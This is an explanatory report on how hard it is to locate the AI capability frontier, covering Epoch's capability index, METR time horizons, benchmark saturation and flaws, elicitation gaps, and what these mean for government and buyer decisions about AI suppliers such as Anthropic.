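# Uncertainty about where the AI capability frontier lies, and what it means for decisions about AI suppliers

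## What the AI capability frontier is, and which decisions depend on it

The AI capability frontier is the most that any existing AI system can do, either overall or in one domain such as cyber operations. Nobody sees all of it, because each developer can test its own internal systems but not those of its rivals. In spring 2026 this became a practical problem for the US government. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier's products from their contracts. About five weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). By mid-April other parts of the government wanted the model. *Trump officials negotiating access to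 Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quoted an official who said the government had to evaluate every model "to see where the frontier of tech is". Anyone who judged Anthropic in March by the models it was then selling would have underestimated its abilities.

The official was talking about systems that already existed. How good AI will become is a separate question, though people often mix the two when they argue about either. In *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, Macgillivray (2024), who had worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, wrote that nobody knows when future systems will gain any particular ability. Nobody knows what they will cost to build either, and so whether there will be a handful of them or a great many. He advised against rules that work only if the future turns out one way. No inspection could have settled his questions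 in 2024. Questions about the present frontier have at least partial answers, but only some people can see them. A researcher at OpenAI can look up how the company's newest internal model did on a test last week. Outsiders can't see that result, and the researcher can't see Anthropic's results. A government or a customer can still learn more about the present frontier, for instance by testing models itself or bargaining for access.

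### Four meanings of "the frontier"

Even when discussing only the present, people use "the frontier" to mean four things that can differ widely. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) quotes a version of the usual definition, in which frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. This doesn't help to choose between the four meanings, because to apply it you already have to know which models are the most advanced and whether a model that no outsider can use counts.

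The public frontier consists of the most capable systems that anyone can buy or download. Most published comparisons cover only these. In November 2026 its main members were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the three companies released or completed them within ten days of each other. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw it later or choose who uses it. A closed-weight model runs on servers belonging to the supplier or its partners, and the supplier can change it or cut a customer off. All eight models on TecAdmin's list for November are closed-weight, including Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba.

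A restricted release is a model that its developer offers only to selected customers or government bodies. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it first needed better safeguards against dangerous outputs, according to a passage from the company that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. So in April the best restricted model was a different and broadly stronger model than the best public one. The gap narrowed in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, and kept Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The November pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos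 5.2, share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. The two are about equally good for drafting contracts, but Mythos 5.2 may be better for finding weaknesses in a power company's network.

An unreleased model is used only by the company that built it. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 while holding back, for months, another model that had reached gold-medal level on the most prestigious mathematics competition. The gap between released and unreleased models may now be wider. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, and some said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had sold. These people are anonymous,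 and many of them are worried about safety, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the claim, though some public evidence supports it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with an unreleased research version of Claude and presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the volunteer communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, said they had verified it. That is strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability but very little evidence of its ability in, say, cyber operations. A regulator may have no right to ask for more. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared frontier AI laws passed or proposed in 2025 and found that some cover only models deployed outside the company,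 while others exempt research without clearly separating it from internal use.

The last meaning is what any of these models could do if someone drew out everything it is capable of. Doing so is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) or a larger budget. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that the many techniques developers apply are mostly ways of harnessing that intelligence. If so, two teams can reach different conclusions about what the same model can do because one worked harder or spent more. Even the developer knows only what its own staff have managed to get out of the model so far.

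One relation between these meanings is simple arithmetic. Public models are some of the existing models, and the maximum over a set can't be lower than the maximum over a part of it. So, with equal effort at elicitation:

best public model ≤ best public or restricted model ≤ best existing model

The best model anyone can buy is therefore only a lower bound on the true frontier. An honest test result is likewise a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation, unless the test's answers had leaked into its training data. But these lower bounds don't show which company is at the frontier. Suppose company A's best public model solves 60% of some set of problems and company B's solves 55%, while A has an unreleased model that solves 70% and B has one that solves 80%. A would lead every published ranking even though B had the most capable model.

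### Tests, harnesses and margins of error

Outsiders mostly use benchmarks to locate the public frontier. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred software bugs, each with an automatic check on whether the repair works. The score is often the share of tasks the model solves. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

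Different tests also have different leaders. In the table that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, the model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, against 62.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On AutomationBench, however, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. Which model is ahead therefore depends on the kind of work. TecAdmin warns that these are the vendor's own numbers, but a company has little reason to invent a result in which its own model loses.

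A model's score also depends on its harness and on how much computation the user lets it use on each task. The harness is the software around a model that lets it run code, read error messages, keep notes and try again. A language model by itself only produces text, so a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. In November the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with the model on its most expensive setting. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the leading models were tied at 62 one setting lower. In that case, which model led depended on how much the user was willing to pay.

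Chance also affects benchmark scores, because a benchmark is a sample of tasks and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval is a range around the measured score that shows the size of this uncertainty. Testers who calculate a 95% interval by the standard method will, over many repetitions, capture the true value about 95% of the time. The true value is the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, the interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. A rival that solved 54 would have an interval that overlaps most of it, and the ranking between them could easily be luck. The test would need about 3,000 tasks to distinguish AutomationBench's 2.5-point gap from chance at the usual 95% level, assuming every task ended in a plain pass or fail and the two runs were independent. It would need fewer if the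 testers compared the two models task by task. The interval accounts only for the luck of the sample, not for a poor harness or a stronger model that nobody entered.

### Decisions that assume a location

Decisions to buy from a supplier, exclude one, restrict exports or pause development all depend on some belief about where the frontier lies and who has reached it. The people making these decisions often don't state that belief.

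A buyer who commits to a single supplier is assuming that nobody else sells anything much better for the job. If the buyer is wrong, it has paid for a second-best model, built its software and its staff's habits around it, and must pay again to leave. If the buyer spreads the work over several suppliers and one of them is far ahead, some of the work runs on worse models, and the only benefit is less dependence on one supplier. Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, told Fortune that it expected minimal impact from the Pentagon's move because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models. The company made that forecast in the first days, before the eventual cost of the change was known.

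Sometimes the ranking hardly matters, because the buyer can't use most of the models on it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* noted that until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. For the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the relevant frontier was the best model its own machines could run. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relays New York Times reporting, intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's Mythos also ran on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks.

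Whoever excludes a supplier assumes that the substitutes are nearly as good. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic on grounds of contract terms and control over the software, and a federal appeals court accepted those grounds in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). How much the government loses by the exclusion depends on capability. If the excluded supplier leads in a domain that matters, the government gives up the best tool there, perhaps without finding out until later. Parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 by late June, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

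An official can also make the opposite mistake and overrate the supplier, so that the government keeps a company it distrusts, or accepts terms it dislikes, for a lead that doesn't exist. Both concerns came up in April. A Defense Department official told Axios that talks with Anthropic had continued only because "these guys are that good", while the official who wanted every model evaluated also accused the company of "fear tactics" in its warnings about Mythos. The accusation is somewhat plausible, because a supplier in a dispute gains from being thought indispensable, and the most detailed public account of the model was Anthropic's own 244-page model card. But Anthropic also gave the model to other companies to test on their own code, which it would be unlikely to do if it were bluffing.

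Export restrictions work by denying a foreign buyer something it can't get elsewhere. If a foreign or open-weight model is about as good, the restriction only sends customers to a competitor. If the country's lead is in unreleased models, restricting products doesn't protect that lead. Acharya and Delaney worry about these internal systems, which they regard as both the greatest US technological advantage and the most likely target for theft.

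A government can also misjudge where the frontier lies by using a proxy for it. Caputo points out that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and that US controls on advanced chips similarly assume that whoever has the most computing power for training will have the best models. He argued in 2025 that the link between training compute and capability was weakening, because developers were improving models through "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it answers.

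OpenAI's figures, which Pachocki published in November 2026, support his view at first but not later. They measure how well each base model, the product of the first and largest training stage, predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference at that stage between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If so, almost all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from elsewhere. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the first stage improved quickly again. A rule based on training scale would have missed much of the progress up to late 2025 and might do better now, but the officials applying it could not have noticed either change at the time. The figures come from one company and a small sample of text, so the pattern they show is also uncertain.

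A developer deciding whether to pause has to judge how close its rivals are. If it wrongly believes it has a comfortable lead, pausing lets a competitor that may be less careful take the lead. If it wrongly believes rivals are close behind, it rushes and gives up time it could have spent on safety work without falling behind. A government that imposes a pause must also decide what to stop. If it halts only releases, developers can keep improving their unreleased models. According to Mills, some people inside the companies favour something like this and would reserve future frontier models for internal use. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against restricting models in this way, on the grounds that a wide gap between internal and public models makes capabilities more likely to outrun society's ability to understand them and concentrates power in the few people who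 have access.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them crosses until it has met a safety condition, and he published OpenAI's figures partly to start that effort. He conceded that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no equivalent figures from other laboratories, which normally treat them as trade secrets. Mowshowitz doubts that the numbers would be comparable even if other laboratories published theirs, since developers train on different data and divide text into different units before they measure.

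## What benchmarks and capability indices can say about who leads

Outsiders can compare models by their test results, but no single benchmark stays useful for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and developers don't all report the same ones. Epoch therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index and its method, so outsiders can judge how much a lead in the ranking means.

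### How Epoch turns many results into one score

The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes the rest of the results from public leaderboards or developers. It then converts every result to a scale from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average, so 25% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.6. If a model has results at several settings, such as more or less reasoning, Epoch keeps the best one on each benchmark. The index therefore estimates what a model can do when the user doesn't care about cost.

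Next, Epoch estimates a capability for each model and, at the same time, a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links these numbers with a formula from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A benchmark's slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

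Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is from models' scores instead of deciding in advance. As *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model rates as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models can't score highly on it. The two ratings depend on each other, but Epoch can estimate both because many models take several of the same tests. If models A and B have both taken one test, and models B and C have both taken another, B's two results help to show how the tests compare in difficulty. Epoch can then compare A with C even though they have no test in common.

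The scores have no natural unit. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and it says that only comparisons between models are meaningful. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024; an earlier estimate was 15.

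One result can reveal a lot or very little about a model. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise together determine how precisely it can measure capability. From Epoch's formulas, a score of p on one benchmark leaves this much uncertainty (one standard deviation) about the model's capability:

uncertainty in points ≈ 2 × noise / (slope × √(p × (1 − p)))

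Noise here means how far real scores scatter around an expected score of 50%. If the noise is 0.1, the typical value Epoch assumes before looking at the data, a score of 50% on a test with ARC-AGI's slope determines a model's capability to within about 1.9 points. A score of 98% determines it only to within about 6.8 points, because near the top of the scale a large difference in capability hardly changes the score. Epoch reduces the uncertainty by combining many tests, but this only works with tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

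### The revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 Epoch switched from a frequentist to a Bayesian method of calculating uncertainty. A frequentist interval reflects how often the method would capture the true value over repeated measurements, whereas a Bayesian interval gives a range of plausible values for the quantity itself. Epoch's software starts with wide, flat ranges for every capability and difficulty. It then draws at least 4,000 complete sets of values, more often choosing sets that fit the observed scores well. A model's index score is its average over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance that the capability lies in that interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because Epoch fixes them at 130 and 150 in every draw. Every other model's interval describes its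 position relative to those two.

Epoch can now also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, which is the share of draws in which it ranks higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Less than three weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, had Astra and Opus 5.5 sharing first place. The revision's new information is in the probabilities, because scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about 1 point on average.

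The new method has a weakness at the top of the scale. Its formula can't produce a score of 100%, so Epoch lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting it. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on this choice. The choice could matter because, on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to about 22 points. A model's other results limit the effect, but if it has several perfect scores, its ranking could still depend partly on an arbitrary cut-off. This problem is growing because it affects the strongest models most.

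### What a two-point lead is worth

In a table that Epoch AI published before the revision, and whose newest model dates from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 156.2 (153.1 to 164.1). The two intervals mostly overlap. At 15 points a year, the 2-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress, while the 10.4-point width of GPT-5.5's interval equals about eight months.

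The models are not necessarily tied. For Opus 4.7 to be better, errors in the two scores would have to account for GPT-5.5's 2-point lead. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, GPT-5.5 has about a 67% chance of being the more capable model. But the errors are probably not independent, since both scores rest on the same estimates of how hard the tests are. If Epoch has overrated the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both scores are too high but the gap hardly changes. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance rises to about 84%. These percentages are rough because the intervals in the table stretch further upwards than downwards.

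Neither figure would meet the usual standard for a scientific discovery, but a buyer choosing between the two with no other reason to prefer either should still pick GPT-5.5. The 99% figure for Astra over Fable 5.1 is more striking because Epoch's scores for those models were only about 3 points apart, at 169 and 166. That gap is almost certainly real, even though it amounts to less than three months of progress.

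The width of the intervals also depends on which Epoch table one uses. The interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 144.2 to 154.3 in the table with GPT-5.5, or about eight months of progress. In the table Epoch used to measure the trend since September 2024, it runs from 145.3 to 148.5, or less than three months. Rankings can also change between editions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in an older table, but GPT-5.2 leads by 153.7 to 153.5 in the later one. Epoch fits all the data together, so new results for other models can shift a model's score even if nobody has tested it again.

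### How long a lead lasts

In Epoch's tables, ordered by release date, the top model changes 17 times between Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and its release of Fable 5 in June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for 47 days. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports a score of 161 for Fable 5, two points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Some leads were much smaller, such as GPT-5 Pro's third of a point over GPT-5, so a slightly different edition of the index would give a slightly different count.

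The leading company changed only 10 times, which matters more to someone choosing a supplier than how often the top model changed. In the other seven cases, one OpenAI model replaced another, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. OpenAI had the top model for about three quarters of the period, and its longest run was seven months, from April to November 2025. Google led four times, once for only two weeks.

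At that rate, the leading company would change about 13 times during a three-year contract, so a buyer cannot expect any one company to lead throughout. The loss from staying with one strong company could still be small. OpenAI was never more than about 4 index points behind the leader in those two years and a quarter, which is roughly three months of progress. A buyer who signed a long contract with OpenAI in early 2024 would have had close to the best general-purpose model throughout that period.

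The larger risk is that a supplier drops out of the leading group. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was less than 5 points behind the leader. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 132.7, and within two weeks OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. The 14-point gap equals about eleven months of progress, and Meta had no model near the top until Muse Spark a year later. A buyer could not have predicted this from a ranking on the day of signing. The possibility that a supplier falls a year behind is therefore a much better argument against a long contract than frequent changes at the top, which are a weak one.

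### METR's time horizon

The 59 benchmarks in the index include the best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

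A time horizon is easier to grasp than an index point, but the method only works if the test includes tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model at that level solves nearly every task in the set, so the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than almost all the tasks tested. The estimate then depends on how METR extends the curve and on a few failures among the longest tasks. If two or three of those runs had ended differently, the estimate could change by days.

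In June 2026 METR published three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The lowest is a day and a half of skilled work and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. By Epoch's rough rule of 5 index points per doubling, that is about 23 points, or a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year. METR said the figures were not robust. A rival would need a very large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol before anyone could detect it with this measure.

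Later in the year METR studied the question through an investigation inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR drew partly on unreleased models that Epoch's public ranking doesn't cover. If the estimate is right, each index point represents less time than the calculations above assume, and a 2-point lead is about three and a half weeks of progress. A leading company that stopped improving would lose its lead sooner, but a company that was behind could also catch up sooner. Epoch's public data are less clear. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above what the earlier trend would have predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point.

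### Saturated and faulty tests

Both the index and the time horizon are running short of tests that are hard for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch maintains, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch's index includes both. A rival model that was far better than Astra at mathematics could score at most two percentage points higher on Tier 4.

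Developers have the same difficulty with their internal tests. Anthropic runs its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, most of those benchmarks were still too easy for the model, which made its score more uncertain. Few results appear in both the internal and public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

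Hard tests are often small because good problems are expensive to write, and this makes the usual error bars misleading. Most testers calculate them with the central limit theorem, which applies to averages of large samples. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that with fewer than a few hundred questions, this method usually understates the uncertainty dramatically. Tier 4 of FrontierMath now has 43 problems. If a model solves 42 of them, the usual method gives a 95% interval from 93% to 102%, although no score can exceed 100%. An exact calculation gives about 88% to 99.9%. A model that scored 90% could therefore be just as good as one that scored 98%.

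Some of the questions are also wrong. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version of FrontierMath, and in 40% of those in Tier 4. It now divides each old score by the share of problems without errors, so a raw score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 becomes 70%. This assumes that no model earns points on a faulty problem. For models that have taken both versions, Epoch uses only the score from the corrected one.

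SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, was for a long time the standard test of programming ability. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores, while the flawed checks lower them. A model that scores well above 84% has probably remembered some answers or happened to write its repairs in the form the checks expect. Two models could therefore swap places in the ranking even if neither is the better programmer.

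Epoch rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026 but still lists it for the index. Epoch estimates the noise in each test separately, so noisy tests have less influence on the scores. This helps with random errors, but it helps less if one developer has trained on the test and another hasn't. Epoch accepts that companies can optimise their models for particular benchmarks. Companies can also choose which results to publish. Epoch limits that problem by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which include results whether or not they flatter the developer.

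Epoch has also tested whether AI could do its own staff's jobs. In October Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart summarised the answer as "not yet". In November Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real Epoch tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The October test was small, and work at one research organisation says little about accounting or logistics. Still, a record score on the index evidently doesn't mean that a model can replace Epoch's staff. The results are less useful for finding the leader, because a pass mark that every model misses doesn't separate them.

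### The "virtual tie"

Much of this would not matter if the leading models were interchangeable. On 3 March, days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued roughly that they are, in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*. They wrote that the best models perform about equally well and that the leading companies overtake each other every few months with small improvements. They said users prefer the best model to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times out of ten, which they called "a virtual tie". They concluded that the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Anthropic.

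Leads have been short and gaps small. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5, although he called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He thought Astra was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. For a person who writes emails and asks general questions, style and convenience may well matter more than a few index points.

But a preference rate is an average over the questions people happened to ask. Suppose that on 80% of questions two models are equally good and users choose at random, while on the other 20% one model is always better. Users will then prefer the better model 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6). The figure that Sanders and Schneier cite would be the same if one model were slightly better at everything. A buyer whose work falls entirely in the 20% would face a large and constant difference that the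 average doesn't show.

Models that are close overall do differ in this way. LeoDex reported that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5. That gap is almost 22 percentage points, although Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only 2 points on Epoch's index. The outlet uses the names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro interchangeably, and a coding benchmark can have the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, so the true gap may be smaller. It would have to be much smaller to count as a tie. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber operations partly because such differences don't show in a single number. For example, a model that scores 155 overall can perform like a 160-point model in mathematics.

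Some leads in one kind of work are small. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists operating a computer through its screen among Astra's clearest technical wins, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of that skill, Astra scored 72.6% against 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Sanders and Schneier may be right about tasks like these.

Rankings also differ on closely matched models. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* notes that Artificial Analysis scored both models at 53, and that LMArena, a site where users compare models, ranked Fable 5.1 first for agents, with overlapping error bars. Epoch, however, was 99% sure that Astra was more capable. All three can be correct, because each measures a different mixture of work. Epoch's 99% means that Astra is very probably better at the mixture of tests in Epoch's index, not that it has a 99% chance of being better at a particular buyer's job. A buyer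 who can afford it should run both models on a sample of its own tasks.

Users also can't express a preference for models they can't try. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a new index from Artificial Analysis although, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192*, nobody outside Google could use it yet. About five weeks before Anthropic announced its restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Sanders and Schneier claimed that the Pentagon could easily replace Claude. That was reasonable for ordinary office work. For cyber operations, the preferences of ordinary users were very weak evidence, because few of them ask a model to break into a network and almost none could use the model that was best at it.

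## Experiments on how much ability a test misses

A test score is a lower bound on ability because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it. The tester may have written a poor prompt, withheld a tool or stopped the run too early. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured and actual ability. Nobody can observe actual ability directly, so most experiments compare an ordinary set-up with a better one.

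The gap affects comparisons between suppliers because it can be larger than the difference between their models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that better elicitation changed results on certain multi-step tasks much more than a newer version of the model did.

### The first estimates, in units of training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. Different techniques help with different tests, so they needed a common unit. They asked how much more computation developers would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the technique:

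compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from a technique is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is what a model without the technique would need to match it. Toolformer, for example, was a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was at least 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

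Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but some techniques made the model much more expensive to run. In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model picked the best. The gain was above 26, but each answer cost 200 times as much.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Many of those papers introduced the technique being measured, and such papers tend to report the tasks on which it works. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains can also be limited to certain tasks. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training computation would, but gave no gain on many other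 language tests. A technique that matches the effect of 20 times the training computation on one test therefore doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with 20 times as much.

Running a model for longer can also replace some of its training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. It estimates that to make up for a tenfold cut in training computation, a developer needs about 25 times as much computation when the model is used. The gains from this extra computation shrink as more is added and eventually stop, and models with more training scored higher at every level of it. A weaker supplier can therefore narrow the gap by running its model for longer, but probably can't close it against a rival that does the same.

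### What a larger token budget adds

Testers usually limit how many tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a model may read or write on each task, mainly to control costs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to find out what abilities tests miss because of these limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation gave its own hacking tasks to models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

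AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

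These tests are cheap for a government at low token limits. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000 per model. With a limit of 1.25 billion tokens, the same test would cost about $125,000 if costs rose in proportion.

The hacking results don't apply equally to other kinds of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five tests in other fields and added AISI's earlier hacking results. They used the same simple harness throughout. It summarised older parts of the work when the model ran out of room, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. These are the average gains from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested:

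| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

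At their usual budgets, the two software tests already show nearly all the ability this method can find. A smaller budget would miss a lot, since AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench by about 25%. HealthBench hardly changed although its budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the test had only 12 problems. The gain amounts to about one and a half problems, and the margin of error is almost as large.

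Newer models usually benefited more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later models generally kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget therefore tends to understate the newest models' ability most. It can make older models look closer to the frontier than they are, so a buyer who relies on it may conclude that an old model is good enough.

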